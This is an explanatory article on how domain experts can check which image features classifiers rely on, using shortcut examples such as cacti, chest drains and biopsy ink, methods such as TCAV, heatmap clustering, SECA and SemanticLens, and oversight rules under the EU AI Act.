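# How domain experts can check what evidence an image classifier uses

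## Why accuracy does not show what an image classifier relies on

An image classifier is a trained model that assigns an image to one of a set of classes. For example, it may classify a photograph of a mole as "benign" or "malignant", a chest X-ray as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia", or a picture of a bird by species. Its developers collect images whose classes they already know, and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match those classes on most of the images. The developers do not write rules for telling the classes apart. After training, they measure accuracy, the share of correct outputs, on a test set of images kept out of training.

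Accuracy measures how often a classifier is right but does not show what evidence it uses, meaning the features of an image that change its output. If erasing a feature changes the predicted class, that feature is part of the classifier's evidence, whether or not a person would think it relevant. Domain experts (people trained in the subject the images show, such as dermatologists, radiologists and ornithologists) usually have firm views about what is relevant, but ordinary training does not pass those views on to the model. The model can rely on any feature that predicts the class in the training images, including the background or a mark left by the camera.

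Some of these features are shortcuts. A shortcut predicts the class in the available data but has no dependable link to it elsewhere.

### A woodpecker and a cactus

Suppose a developer gathers 200 photographs, 100 of woodpeckers and 100 of other birds. Most of the woodpecker photographs come from a desert, and 90 of them contain a cactus, compared with only 10 of the photographs of other birds. In the extreme case, a classifier could respond only to cacti, labeling a photograph "woodpecker" if it contains a cactus and "other bird" if it doesn't.

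| Photographs | Number | Output | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woodpecker, cactus | 90 | woodpecker | 90 |
| Woodpecker, no cactus | 10 | other bird | 0 |
| Other bird, cactus | 10 | woodpecker | 0 |
| Other bird, no cactus | 90 | other bird | 90 |

That makes 180 correct outputs out of 200, or 90%. If we then test the classifier on images of 100 woodpeckers and 100 other birds from a forest where no cacti grow, it outputs "other bird" every time. It is right for 100 of the 200 images, or 50%, but misses every woodpecker.

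A classifier that responded to bills and plumage but made 20 mistakes on blurred pictures would also score 90% on the first set, so accuracy alone cannot distinguish it from the one that relied on cacti. Drawing a test set at random from the same collection does not help much, because cacti and woodpeckers appear together just as often there. Testing on photographs from another region would expose the failure, but even if accuracy fell from 90% to 50%, the developer would not know from the drop that the cactus was the cause.

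Breaking the accuracy down can reveal more, but only if someone already suspects the cactus. Splitting the 200 photographs by cactus alone shows no difference in accuracy, since the classifier is right on 90 of the 100 with a cactus and 90 of the 100 without. Splitting them by both cactus and bird, as in the table, shows two groups in which every output is wrong. But a photograph has many features one could tabulate, and nobody would choose the cactus without first thinking of it. Explanation tools are useful here because they can point to the cactus before anyone suspects it.

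Statistics alone also cannot determine whether the cactus is a shortcut, because that judgement requires knowledge of birds and of where people will use the classifier. Some desert woodpeckers nest in cacti, so an ornithologist in Arizona might accept the plant as a weak clue. The same ornithologist would reject it for a classifier that people will use in Norway.

*Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (Durak, Akinci D'Antonoli, Bagci and colleagues, 2026), a review for practising radiologists, describes real cases of the same kind. Classifiers for pneumonia and COVID-19 relied on signs of portable X-ray equipment and on the way a particular institution takes its images. Classifiers for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, relied on the chest drains that doctors use to treat it. This shortcut is especially bad because patients who still need a diagnosis don't have a drain. In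 mammography, classifiers trained on one manufacturer's images picked up characteristics of that manufacturer's equipment and did worse on images from other machines.

### Reviewing one prediction and checking a whole dataset

A radiologist at work sees one image at a time, with the classifier's output and perhaps an explanation of it. If the output is wrong or seems to rely on a chest drain, she may notice and overrule it in time to help the patient, but she cannot tell from one case how often the same problem occurs. Similarly, someone who checked the 200 bird photographs one at a time would find nine out of ten outputs correct, and the 20 errors would look ordinary until someone compared them with each other.

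A dataset check measures which features change a classifier's output across many images, in which classes and how often. Done before the classifier is used, it can show that the classifier relies on cacti throughout the dataset while the developer still has time to retrain it, restrict it to deserts or abandon it. The check cannot show a radiologist whether the label on a particular new X-ray is correct. It is also limited by the images in the dataset, so images from one hospital may not show how another hospital's scanner will affect the outputs. Experts still need to review single predictions because those reviews and dataset checks catch different failures.

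*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) makes a related distinction for systems already in use. A person may watch a system in real time and step in before an output takes effect, or may read its logs daily or audit it weekly and correct its future behaviour. Periodic review, like a dataset check, covers many outputs together, but it happens after the classifier has begun to affect people.

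### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

European law on human oversight is mostly about systems in use. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes many medical devices with AI in them but is unlikely to include the woodpecker classifier. As adopted in 2024, the article requires developers to build these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they operate. The overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, watch for anomalies and unexpected performance, and interpret its output correctly. They must also stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on it, and be able to disregard an output or stop the system. Baum and Laux interpret this as requiring that overseers be properly prepared and really able to intervene, so someone who approves every output without exercising judgement would not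 count as overseeing the system.

The article does not require a check of the classifier's evidence across a dataset before use. Reliance on chest drains is plainly a limitation that overseers ought to understand, so a developer might well run such a check to inform them. But the article does not specify how to identify such limitations. It mentions interpretation tools only as an example of what to take into account when people interpret outputs, and it does not require a domain expert to examine the evidence.

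It is also unclear how an auditor would establish that oversight works. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, see no standards that auditors could easily turn into tests. They describe a choice between checklists and experiments. Checklists take few resources, but a system that nobody oversees well can pass them. Experiments measure whether overseers catch bad outputs, but they take many resources and their results may not carry over from one setting to another.

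The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in listed areas such as employment and credit assessment. For AI in products that EU product-safety law already covers, they now start on 2 August 2028. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the same dates and places medical devices under the later one. The regulation also allows the European Commission to limit several of the duties, including those in Article 14, for products whose sector rules protect people at least as well. The duties that will apply to the maker of a radiology classifier in 2028 are therefore still somewhat uncertain.

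### Explanations of one image and of many

A single-image explanation is an account of why the classifier gave one image its class. It is often a heatmap (also called a saliency map), an overlay that scores each pixel by its estimated influence on the output. On a woodpecker photograph, warm colours over the cactus would suggest that the cactus influenced the output for that photograph.

A dataset-level explanation describes what the classifier relies on across many images. *Best of both worlds* (2021) says that such explanations highlight the features that the model uses "on average" to predict a class. Many of the methods for producing them use concepts, which are features that people can name, such as "striped wing" or "ruler in the picture". Names matter because a heatmap shows only where the important evidence is, and the viewer has to work out which feature there mattered. A highlighted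 patch on a wing could mean the stripe, the colour or the outline, and someone has to decide which before the feature can be counted across images.

Both kinds of explanation can mislead. Durak and colleagues separate two properties that people easily confuse. An explanation is plausible if it fits what an expert would expect, and faithful if it reflects the computation the model actually performed. A faithful heatmap of the cactus classifier would look implausible to an ornithologist, which would help them spot the problem. A heatmap that highlights the bird when the output depends on the cactus is worse, because an expert can't tell by looking that it is wrong. As evidence that this can happen, Durak and colleagues cite work by Adebayo and others, who progressively scrambled what a model had learned and found that several widely used methods still produced similar heatmaps. Domain experts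 can therefore judge plausibility by eye, but they need tests on the model itself to judge faithfulness.

It is hard to say how common each kind of explanation is, even in a field as closely studied as cancer imaging. In *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging*, Fotopoulos, Ladakis and colleagues (2026) reviewed 371 studies published between 2017 and 2024. They recorded whether each study explained single predictions or the model's behaviour across the dataset, but their article gives no totals for the two. It does give totals for the methods used. In 305 of the studies, researchers explained the model only after training it, and 163 of those (53%) used visualisations such as heatmaps, which normally explain one image at a time. Another 111 scored the relevance of features, which researchers can do for one patient or add up over a group. These figures suggest that single-image explanations are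 more common, but don't establish it.

Of the 371 studies that Fotopoulos and colleagues reviewed, only 193 (52%) reported any validation of their explanations. The most common method, used in 104 studies, was expert or user judgement, which typically tested only plausibility by asking whether the explanations looked reasonable. The review excluded dermoscopy (magnified photographs of the skin) and histopathology, so its counts can't be applied to dermatologists or pathologists.

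### Three ways of involving experts

In the requirements-first approach, experts write a requirement list of what the classifier should and should not use before anyone has produced an explanation. For woodpeckers, an ornithologist might list the shape of the bill, the plumage and the way the bird props itself against a trunk, and might rule out the sky and the photographer's watermark. Someone then compares the classifier's evidence with the list. Because the experts write the list first, they cannot fit it to the explanations. However, the list will not rule out irrelevant evidence that the experts did not think of, such as cacti.

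In the reverse approach, explanations first, experts look at what the tools produce, name what they see and judge whether the classifier should be using it. *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (2020) gives an early example, with networks trained on images of healthy and fungus-infected sugar beet leaf discs. The researchers produced heatmaps and grouped similar ones, and a plant biologist reviewed the networks' predictions and explanations. She decided that relying on the background was always wrong and marked the plant tissue as the part that should count. Nobody had to foresee the problem, but the verdict was one person's, and an expert who sees an explanation may find a justification for it that she would never have written down unprompted.

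The remaining approach is to collect both accounts and compare them, ideally with the experts writing their list before they see any explanations. The comparison is useful mainly for the disagreements it reveals. A cactus that appears in the explanations but not on the list may be a shortcut, or it may be a fair clue that the ornithologist forgot to mention. If the bill is on the list but never appears in the explanations, the classifier may not use bills, or the tool may be bad at displaying them. A comparison takes more of the experts' time than either account alone, and whether it finds enough extra to justify that time needs to be tested.

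All of these approaches need people who know the subject, and they are scarce. Many studies of explanation tools recruited crowd workers or machine-learning practitioners instead, and their results may not hold for radiologists. *When a Relation Tells More Than a Concept* (2024) is an exception. It tested explanations of a bird classifier, partly because its researchers expected experts to be easier to find for birds. Two specialists from a Bavarian bird conservation association and a biologist trained in identifying species helped prepare the material. Experts in ornithology and birding then ranked the explanations by how useful they were for telling two species apart. Such a ranking measures how helpful experts find an explanation, but not whether they would notice a classifier relying on the cactus.

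## From explanations of single images to a statement about the whole dataset

A heatmap can suggest that a cactus influenced the output for one woodpecker photograph. To say that the classifier relies on cacti throughout the dataset, someone has to combine hundreds of such explanations or measure the effect of cacti in another way. There are several methods for this, which differ mainly in what people have to supply.

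| Method | What people supply | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging heatmaps over a marked region | A feature to check and its outline in each image | The feature's average influence, class by class |
| Testing a concept | Example images of the concept | The fraction of a class's images whose score rises with the concept |
| Grouping similar heatmaps | A judgement on each group, once the groups exist | Groups of images with similar heatmaps |
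| Naming highlighted regions | Names for what the heatmaps highlight | Counts and rules that link the names to outputs |

### Averaging heatmaps over a marked region

Doctors mark the site of a skin biopsy with ink, which then shows up in clinical photographs. In *Global Saliency*, Pfau, Young and colleagues (2019) measured how much this ink influenced classifiers of skin lesions. Three of the four researchers belonged to a dermatology department, but the team recruited no experts or other participants. Their dataset had 12,563 photographs in seven classes, including melanoma, ordinary moles and "Other".

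The method needs a heatmap and an outline of the ink for each photograph. Drawing thousands of outlines by hand would take too long, so the researchers trained a second network to find ink. They trained it on 300 outlines that simple colour rules had produced and that they had checked by eye. For each photograph $X$, they then averaged the heatmap's values over the ink pixels:

$$m(X) = \frac{1}{|A(X)|}\sum_{(i,j)\in A(X)} g(X)_{i,j}$$

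Here $A(X)$ is the set of ink pixels and $g(X)_{i,j}$ is the heatmap's value at pixel $(i,j)$. The "global saliency" of ink for a class is the average of $m(X)$ over all the test photographs in that class.

Suppose a heatmap has 100 pixels whose values add up to 0.8. If ink covers 10 of them and their values add up to 0.4, the ink pixels average 0.04. The other 90 pixels average about 0.0044, so an ink pixel has, on average, about nine times as much influence as a pixel elsewhere.

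Averages across photographs make sense only if all the heatmaps use the same scale. Some heatmap methods ensure this by making the values add up to the classifier's confidence in its output, a property called completeness. For other methods, one can rescale the values or compute what share of the highest-scoring 2% of pixels lies on ink.

Pfau and colleagues trained the same kind of network on three versions of the data to test whether the measure responds to a real shortcut.

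| Training set | Share of images with ink |
|---|---|
| Baseline | From 48% (moles) to 76% (actinic keratosis), with melanoma at 58% |
| Unbiased | 66% in every class |
| Ink-only | 100% in every class |

Ink helps to predict the class only in the baseline set, so if the measure works, the influence of ink should differ more between classes for the baseline network than for the other two. It did, apart from the "Other" class. The variance between classes was 0.007 for the baseline network and 0.003 for the unbiased one, but this difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.33).

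A separate test gave stronger evidence because it didn't depend on heatmaps. The researchers covered everything except the ink and ran the classifiers again. The baseline network gave the same output as before for 52% of the images, even though the lesion was hidden. The unbiased network changed its output to "Other" for 79% of the images.

The effect of ink also depended on the class. Photographs where ink had more influence were more often classified correctly if they showed melanoma or seborrheic keratosis (a harmless growth), but less often if they showed other lesions. A dermatologist who reviewed only the classifier's mistakes would therefore miss many of the images where ink mattered. Ink was no more common on melanoma than on most other lesions, so its frequency alone doesn't explain this pattern. Pfau and colleagues suggest that ink looks like dark skin pigment, but they did not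 test this.

The results also varied with the choice of heatmap and averaging rule, and two of the four combinations tested did not predict the classifier's errors. The biggest limitation, though, is that someone has to suspect ink before measuring it. The method can check an item that experts have already ruled out on a requirement list, but it won't find a shortcut that nobody has thought of.

### Testing a concept

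Some concepts are hard to outline. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), a method that needs only example images, in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. TCAV uses the long list of numbers that each layer of a neural network computes from an image, called the image's internal representation at that layer.

To test for cacti, an analyst collects some pictures of cacti and some random pictures, runs both sets through the network and records their representations at one layer. A simple algorithm then finds the plane that best separates the two sets. The direction perpendicular to the plane, pointing towards the cactus pictures, is the concept activation vector $v_C^l$ for concept $C$ at layer $l$.

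Next, the analyst takes each woodpecker photograph and computes whether the "woodpecker" score would rise if its representation moved a tiny step in that direction. If $f_l(x)$ is the representation of image $x$ and $h_{l,k}$ is the function that turns a representation into a score for class $k$, the rate of change is

$$S_{C,k,l}(x) = \nabla h_{l,k}(f_l(x)) \cdot v_C^l$$

The TCAV score is the fraction of the class's images, $X_k$, for which this number is positive:

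$$\mathrm{TCAV} = \frac{\text{number of images in } X_k \text{ with } S_{C,k,l}(x) > 0}{\text{number of images in } X_k}$$

If making the representation more cactus-like raises the "woodpecker" score for 90 of 100 woodpecker photographs, the TCAV score is 0.9. The formula counts a tiny rise the same as a large one and includes photographs with no cactus in them, so a score of 0.9 does not mean that cacti account for 90% of the classifier's decisions. An analyst who wants to know how much the outputs depend on cacti needs another test.

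Any set of pictures, even a random one, will produce some direction. Kim and colleagues therefore repeated the procedure with different random pictures, typically 500 times, and kept a concept only if its scores differed significantly from 0.5. For a zebra classifier, they used this check to rule out misleading high scores for "dotted", which left "striped" as the most important concept.

They also tested TCAV on networks whose evidence they could establish independently. They took pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, wrote the class name on each as a caption, and trained four networks on versions with different shares of wrong captions. They then removed the captions and measured accuracy, which would drop if a network had relied on them. The TCAV scores agreed well with the results. For cabs, all four networks relied more on the picture than on the caption. For cucumbers, networks trained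 with more wrong captions relied more on the picture and had higher TCAV scores for it. Crowd workers shown heatmaps from two of these networks identified the more important feature only 52% of the time, where chance was 50%.

A doctor took part in a test of TCAV on a classifier that graded diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, from 0 (none) to 4 (most severe). For grade 1, a kind of aneurysm more typical of grade 2 had a relatively high TCAV score. This was consistent with the classifier's errors, as it often gave grade 2 to eyes that were really grade 1. The doctor said she would like to tell the model to give this sign less weight for grade 1. The result is encouraging, but the test involved only one doctor and did not check whether following her advice would have helped.

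Collecting the examples can be a lot of work. Balayn, Soilis and colleagues (2021) write in *What do You Mean?* that each concept requires 50 to 150 images, although Kim and colleagues sometimes needed only 30. The examples should also differ from the random pictures only in whether they show the concept. Photographs of cacti usually contain sand and bright sky, so a direction learned from them might represent deserts in general. *Overlooked Factors in Concept Based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, 2023) lists the choice of dataset as one such factor.

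Later methods try to find the concepts automatically. ACE, by Ghorbani and others, cuts images into segments, groups similar segments and then tests each group with TCAV. Balayn and colleagues found that its groups tended to reflect simple properties such as colour, and that it failed on concepts made of several parts. *CRAFT* breaks the network's internal representations down into concepts and shows what the network responded to and where in the image it was. Many automatic methods produce noisy patches because they crop images at random or segment them without regard to the network's activity. A more recent paper by Bianchi, Campi and colleagues, *Activation-Based Concept Extraction for Explainability in Image Classification*, addresses this problem. These methods spare experts the work of collecting examples, but somebody still has to look at the resulting patches and decide what they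 show.

### Grouping similar heatmaps

Clever Hans was a horse who seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to the body language of the people around him. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) used his name for models that likewise get the right answer from incidental cues. They proposed a partly automated method, Spectral Relevance Analysis, to distinguish such models from ones with a sound strategy.

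Heatmap clustering starts with one heatmap for each image in a class. Software shrinks the heatmaps to the same size, turns each into a list of numbers, and computes how similar each pair is. It then sorts them into groups of similar heatmaps. A person looks at a few images from each group and works out what they have in common. In the bird dataset, one group might contain heatmaps with a tall bright stripe beside the bird, where an ornithologist looking at the images would recognise a cactus.

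An expert doesn't have to suspect the cactus in advance and can review a few groups instead of thousands of images. The plant biologist in the sugar beet study worked with such groups. But software that compares heatmaps pixel by pixel depends heavily on position. A watermark that is always in the bottom left corner will produce a clear group, but images with a cactus may be scattered across several groups if it stands to the left of the bird in some and to the right in others. A shortcut that affects only a few images may also go unnoticed in a large group.

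*Insights into Data through Model Behaviour* (Wong, Dorfman and colleagues, 2021) illustrates what an open-ended search can find, although the study did not group heatmaps. The researchers trained trial models on two collections of lung CT scans and used an explanation tool, which Wong had helped develop, to identify what drove the predictions. The models were using the effects of wrong calibration data, padding added around the scans, circular artefacts and the table on which the patient lay. The researchers corrected these problems and report that the resulting models performed better. They don't mention any radiologists checking the findings. They also don't report how many scans each problem affected, so one can't tell whether the table influenced nearly every prediction or only a handful.

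### Naming the highlighted regions and counting the names

Counting is the main purpose of SECA, the method that Balayn and colleagues introduced in 2021. They begin with heatmaps for a set of images and ask crowd workers to name each thing in the highlighted areas, along with properties such as its colour. This gives a table with a row for each image, recording which concepts are present and what the classifier's output was. A few rows for the birds might look like this:

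| Photograph | Named in the highlighted areas | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | cactus, blue sky | woodpecker |
| 2 | cactus, striped wing | woodpecker |
| 3 | branch, striped wing | other bird |
| 4 | blue sky | other bird |

The classifier output "woodpecker" for both photographs with a highlighted cactus and for one of the two with a highlighted striped wing. Four photographs are too few to prove anything, but the same pattern across 200 would be hard to dismiss.

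Standard statistical tools can also do this counting for combinations of concepts. Association rule mining searches the table for combinations that often occur with a particular output. A decision tree predicts the output from a series of yes-or-no questions about the concepts. In one of Balayn and colleagues' examples, a highlighted cross sign together with a flashing light is associated with the output "ambulance". An auditor can also test a suspicion, such as whether blue sky is associated with that output. Auditors can therefore use the same table to check a list of requirements or to explore without one.

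The researchers tested SECA on classifiers with known biases, which they created by selecting the training images. Balayn (2023) later published the images, heatmaps and names in *Datasets for the evaluation of explainability methods for computer vision models*. The collection includes ambulances and vans, men and women, and four versions of a set with lobsters, sharks and trout. Balayn and colleagues concluded that SECA's explanations were more varied and informative than those of the methods they compared it with.

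Crowd workers did the naming. This is reasonable for ambulances, but most crowd workers could not name the structures in a chest X-ray, so a hospital would have to pay radiologists to do it. The researchers considered automatic labelling, but the software they tried in 2021 treated a whole ambulance as one object and labelled it a bus. In *Interpretable Network Visualizations*, Bianchi, De Santis and colleagues (2024) also kept people involved, but they aimed to explain the network's whole process of extracting features, whereas ordinary heatmaps show only the image areas that led to the final class.

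SECA's table also contains only associations. If heatmaps always highlight the cactus and the sky together, counting them in more images will not show which one the classification depends on.

### Why the choice of images matters

A computer can average heatmaps over a whole dataset at little cost. When people have to look at the images, they usually see only a sample, and a rare shortcut may not be in it. If a shortcut appears in a fraction $p$ of the images, a random sample of $n$ images contains at least one of them with probability

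$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If a shortcut appears in 2% of images, a random sample of 20 images has a 33% chance of including at least one with the shortcut, and a sample of 100 has an 87% chance. Reaching 95% takes 149 images.

A reader can see such an image without noticing the shortcut. One highlighted cactus looks like an accident, and most people would want to see it at least twice before calling it a pattern. Even then, they might not see it as a problem. The last column below assumes that a reader recognises the problem in half of the affected images, independently each time.

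| Images viewed | At least one affected | At least two affected | At least one recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 33% | 6% | 18% |
| 100 | 87% | 60% | 63% |

The assumption of one half is only for illustration, and it is probably generous for a reader who doesn't know what to look for.

Sampling by class can make affected images easier to connect, because they appear next to each other. Suppose the dataset has seven classes of equal size and the shortcut affects only one of them, appearing in 14% of its images. If an expert views 20 images from each class, 140 in total, the chance of seeing at least one affected image is about 95%, hardly better than for 140 images drawn from the whole dataset. But the 20 images from the affected class would include about three with the shortcut.

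Many experiments on explanations leave out the search for faulty cases. In *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging*, Idahl, Lyu and colleagues (2021) point out that researchers often show participants only faulty cases, or use data in which every case is faulty. In practice, people would also waste time on normal cases. The paper is about text classifiers and reports no experiment with people, but its argument applies equally to images.

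In their example, they trained a classifier of film reviews after removing every negative review that contained the word "movie", so that the word became a sign of a positive review. On test reviews containing the word, the classifier did no better than chance (47.5%). Fewer than 3.3% of the reviews were affected, so a random sample of 20 would include any of them at most about half the time. A participant who saw five affected reviews in a row would probably notice the word, but that would be little evidence that a developer would find it in the full dataset.

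I think this is a serious problem for any study that reports a high detection rate without saying how it chose the images.

Idahl and colleagues consider grouping explanations, as Lapuschkin and colleagues do, a promising way to reduce the effort of searching. Scalpel-HS, a tool with a similar purpose, chooses representative images for people to review.

### Heatmaps that barely depend on the model

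Viewing more images doesn't help if the heatmaps are wrong. The experiments with scrambled models that Durak and colleagues cite come from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018). A classifier stores what it has learned in its weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Replacing the weights with random numbers erases what the classifier has learned, so a heatmap that explains the classifier should change completely.

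Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of a large image classifier with random values in 17 stages, starting near the output, and made new heatmaps at each stage. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test because their heatmaps changed clearly. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their heatmaps showed no change at any stage. The researchers also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the labels. These networks did no better than chance on new images, yet Guided Backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the picture.

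Some results were harder to judge by eye. In heatmaps made with integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several stages of scrambling the network, so an ornithologist could easily have believed that the scrambled network was relying on the bird. But the method also scores whether each pixel counts for or against the class, and when the researchers included this in the comparison, the correlation with the original heatmap fell to about zero almost immediately.

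Integrated gradients heatmaps are easy to average because the method's completeness property makes their values comparable across photographs, but that property does not make them faithful. Passing the test doesn't show that they are faithful either, since it shows only that a heatmap depends on the weights, and such a heatmap can still highlight the wrong pixels.

### Heatmaps unsuited to the network

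Grad-CAM passed those tests but did badly in a study of factory inspection. In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, Jia, Zhao and Li (2026) trained four kinds of network to classify defects on silicon wafers, the discs that manufacturers cut into computer chips. They made heatmaps with Grad-CAM for three of the networks and with attention rollout for the fourth, a vision transformer. Attention rollout follows how a vision transformer passes information between parts of an image. They tested the heatmaps by computer, without human participants.

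The main test erased pixels in the order the heatmap ranked them, starting with the highest, and tracked the classifier's confidence in its original output. If the ranking is good, confidence drops sharply early on and the area under the curve is small. The area was 0.211 for the vision transformer with attention rollout and between 0.432 and 0.525 for the three networks with Grad-CAM, even though those three classified the wafers more accurately.

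For two of the Grad-CAM networks, the heatmaps had almost no relation to where the defects were, with average correlations of 0.037 and 0.015, compared with 0.318 for the vision transformer. One network's heatmaps had nearly the same blob in the upper left corner for all nine classes. Averaging would make this worse, because it reduces random errors but preserves an error that is the same every time. The average of 10,000 such heatmaps would clearly highlight that corner, even though it might not matter.

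To check whether these networks really relied on odd parts of the wafer, Jia and colleagues used RISE, a slower method that hides random parts of an image 4,000 times and records how the output changes. Its heatmaps scored between 0.091 and 0.130 for all four networks, so Grad-CAM had missed many of the influential pixels.

But for one network tested on photographs of other industrial products, RISE did worse than Grad-CAM, scoring 0.886 against 0.413. The scores also depend on how pixels are erased. When the researchers blurred the wafer pixels instead of setting them to zero, the vision transformer's score rose to 0.693, and a Grad-CAM network did best with 0.559. A hospital therefore can't choose a heatmap method from these results alone. They suggest that it should test the method on its own classifier and images, preferably with more than one way of erasing pixels.

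### Overlap with what experts marked

An auditor can ask experts to mark the relevant regions and then measure how well the heatmaps match them. A good match shows that the explanation is plausible, but the classifier may still depend on something else. In *Grounding Image Composition with Label-Conditioned Visual Evidence*, Dadras, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured overlap with experts' markings separately from the effect on a classifier.

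The labels described photographic composition, such as "diagonal" and "symmetric". Three experts, all with formal education in art or design and more than five years of professional experience, marked the regions that explained the label in 1,327 pairs of a photograph and a label. The researchers then replaced various regions with the image's average colour and measured how far the classifier's score for the label fell. They measured overlap with the Dice score, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas, so 1 means a perfect match.

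| Region replaced | Overlap with experts | Fall in score |
|---|---|---|
| The experts' region | 1.00 | 2.03 |
| A random region of the same size | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| A region predicted by a trained network | 0.60 | 2.80 |
| Up to three segments chosen to match the experts | 0.67 | 1.31 |
| Up to three segments chosen from the label's typical layout | 0.41 | 1.75 |
| The whole image | 0.41 | 4.08 |

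Replacing the experts' regions had about five times the effect of replacing random regions of the same size, so the classifier clearly used evidence in them. Among the other regions, however, those that overlapped more with the experts' regions did not always have a larger effect. The segments chosen to match the experts' regions had the highest overlap, 0.67, but a smaller effect than segments with an overlap of 0.41. Size explains some of this, because replacing a larger region usually removes more evidence. Replacing the whole image had the largest effect.

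The experts did not fully agree with each other either. Their regions overlapped by an average of 0.74 between two experts, so a region that matched one expert's exactly would still differ from another's. To find out whether a classifier relies on a region, an auditor has to change the region and see what happens to the output. Covering the region with a grey patch or blurring it can itself confuse the classifier, which is one reason to use counterfactual images that still look like real photographs.

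## Experts write down what the classifier should use

Erasing a region or object shows whether the output depends on it, but someone has to choose what to erase. In the requirements-first approach, experts make that choice in advance when they list their requirements.

### From a written statement to a test

First, the experts state what the classifier should and should not use. For the desert woodpeckers, an ornithologist might list only three items. The barred back and the head markings are required, so the output should depend on them. The cactus is forbidden, so adding or removing it should not change the output.

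Then someone, usually an engineer, turns each item into something that software can measure. It can take several forms:

- A region, such as an outline of the bird's back in every photograph.
- A concept, which the engineer defines with example pictures of barred backs, or with a phrase if the software can match phrases to images.
- A logical rule that combines concepts, such as "barred back AND (red cap OR striped face)".

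Turning the expert's description into outlines, example pictures or rules can change its meaning. An outline of the bird's back includes both the bars and the colour of the feathers, and if every example picture shows a bird clinging to a trunk, the concept may represent trunks. The ornithologist should check the outlines, pictures or rules before the engineer uses them.

Finally, the engineer tests the classifier, for example by editing one feature at a time in the 100 woodpecker photographs and counting how often the output changes. Before running the test, she should decide how often the output must change for a feature to count as used, say in 5% of the edited photographs, because she may be tempted to adjust the threshold after seeing the results.

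### Four possible results

Suppose the classifier relies on several features, and the engineer gets these (invented) results:

| Group | Edit | Outputs that change | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required and used | Paint the barred back plain | 40 of 100 | The classifier meets the requirement |
| Required but unused | Paint out the head markings | 2 of 100 | It fails the requirement |
| Forbidden and used | Remove the cactus | 35 of 90 | It breaks the prohibition |
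| Used but not on the list | Turn the blue sky grey | 20 of 100 | Nothing, until an expert judges the sky |

Only the first three rows test the list. In each, the engineer started from a listed item, measured it, and could tell from the item whether the result met the requirement. The sky isn't on the list, so there was no requirement to check it against. The engineer also had no reason to edit it, and testing only the three listed items would have missed it.

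A "required but unused" result also needs careful interpretation. If the classifier can recognise a woodpecker from either the back or the head, painting out the head alone will rarely change the output. The engineer would have to paint out both and see whether the output changes more often than it does with only the back painted out.

### SemanticLens: a melanoma classifier and a clinical checklist

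Concept tests such as TCAV also miss anything that is not on the list, as Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*. Their method starts from the classifier's neurons, which each compute a number from the image, and tries to match every neuron in a layer to an item on the list.

They used it on a classifier that separates melanoma from other skin lesions. Dermatologists already have a checklist for melanoma, the ABCDE rule (asymmetry, border, colour, diameter and evolving), which the researchers turned into phrases such as "ragged border" and "blue-white veil". They took the forbidden items, including rulers, plasters, hairs and red skin, from earlier studies. The list therefore came from published work, not from dermatologists recruited for the audit.

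For each neuron, the software finds the 20 test images that activate it most and crops them to the part that matters. A second model, trained to match skin images with text, turns each crop into a vector (a list of numbers), and the software averages these into one vector $\vartheta_k$ for neuron $k$. The same model turns each phrase on the list into a vector. The neuron's score for the forbidden items is

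$$a_k^{\text{forbidden}} = \max_{f}\left\{ s(\vartheta_f, \vartheta_k) - s(\vartheta_{\varnothing}, \vartheta_k) \right\}$$

where $\vartheta_f$ is the vector for forbidden phrase $f$, $\vartheta_{\varnothing}$ is the vector for an empty phrase, and $s$ measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. The score for the required items works the same way.

Suppose a neuron's similarity is 0.30 to "ruler visible", 0.19 to the closest required phrase and 0.22 to the empty phrase. Subtracting the empty phrase's similarity gives scores of 0.08 for the forbidden items and −0.03 for the required ones, so it counts as a ruler neuron. If both scores were below zero, it would go into a third group, for unexpected concepts. People have to write the list and inspect this third group. Only the matching runs without human intervention, although Fraunhofer HHI (2025), the researchers' institute,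 describes the method as a whole that way.

A classifier with a ruler neuron can detect rulers, but its outputs may not depend on them, so Dreyer and colleagues also computed how much each neuron contributed to the outputs. The classifier had neurons for several legitimate signs, including blue-white veils and irregular streaks. But red skin and blue plasters contributed strongly to the output "other", and scale bars contributed slightly more to "melanoma". The researchers report each concept's highest contribution on the test set, not its average, so these figures don't show how many images scale bars affected.

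Turning the signs into phrases also caused some problems. "Evolving" refers to change over time, which a single photograph can't show, so the researchers used phrases such as "crusty surface" and "bleeding" instead. Their list also included "larger than 6mm" as a sign of melanoma, but the classifier was not allowed to use rulers, so it is unclear how it could judge millimetres without a scale.

The team tried the same approach on a classifier of everyday photographs, using the class "ox". No neuron matched Angus or Hereford, two cattle breeds the researchers had looked for. Some influential neurons matched nothing on an initial list, and when the researchers inspected the images, they found palm trees, watermarks and Indian people, such as farmers ploughing with oxen. They added these to the forbidden items.

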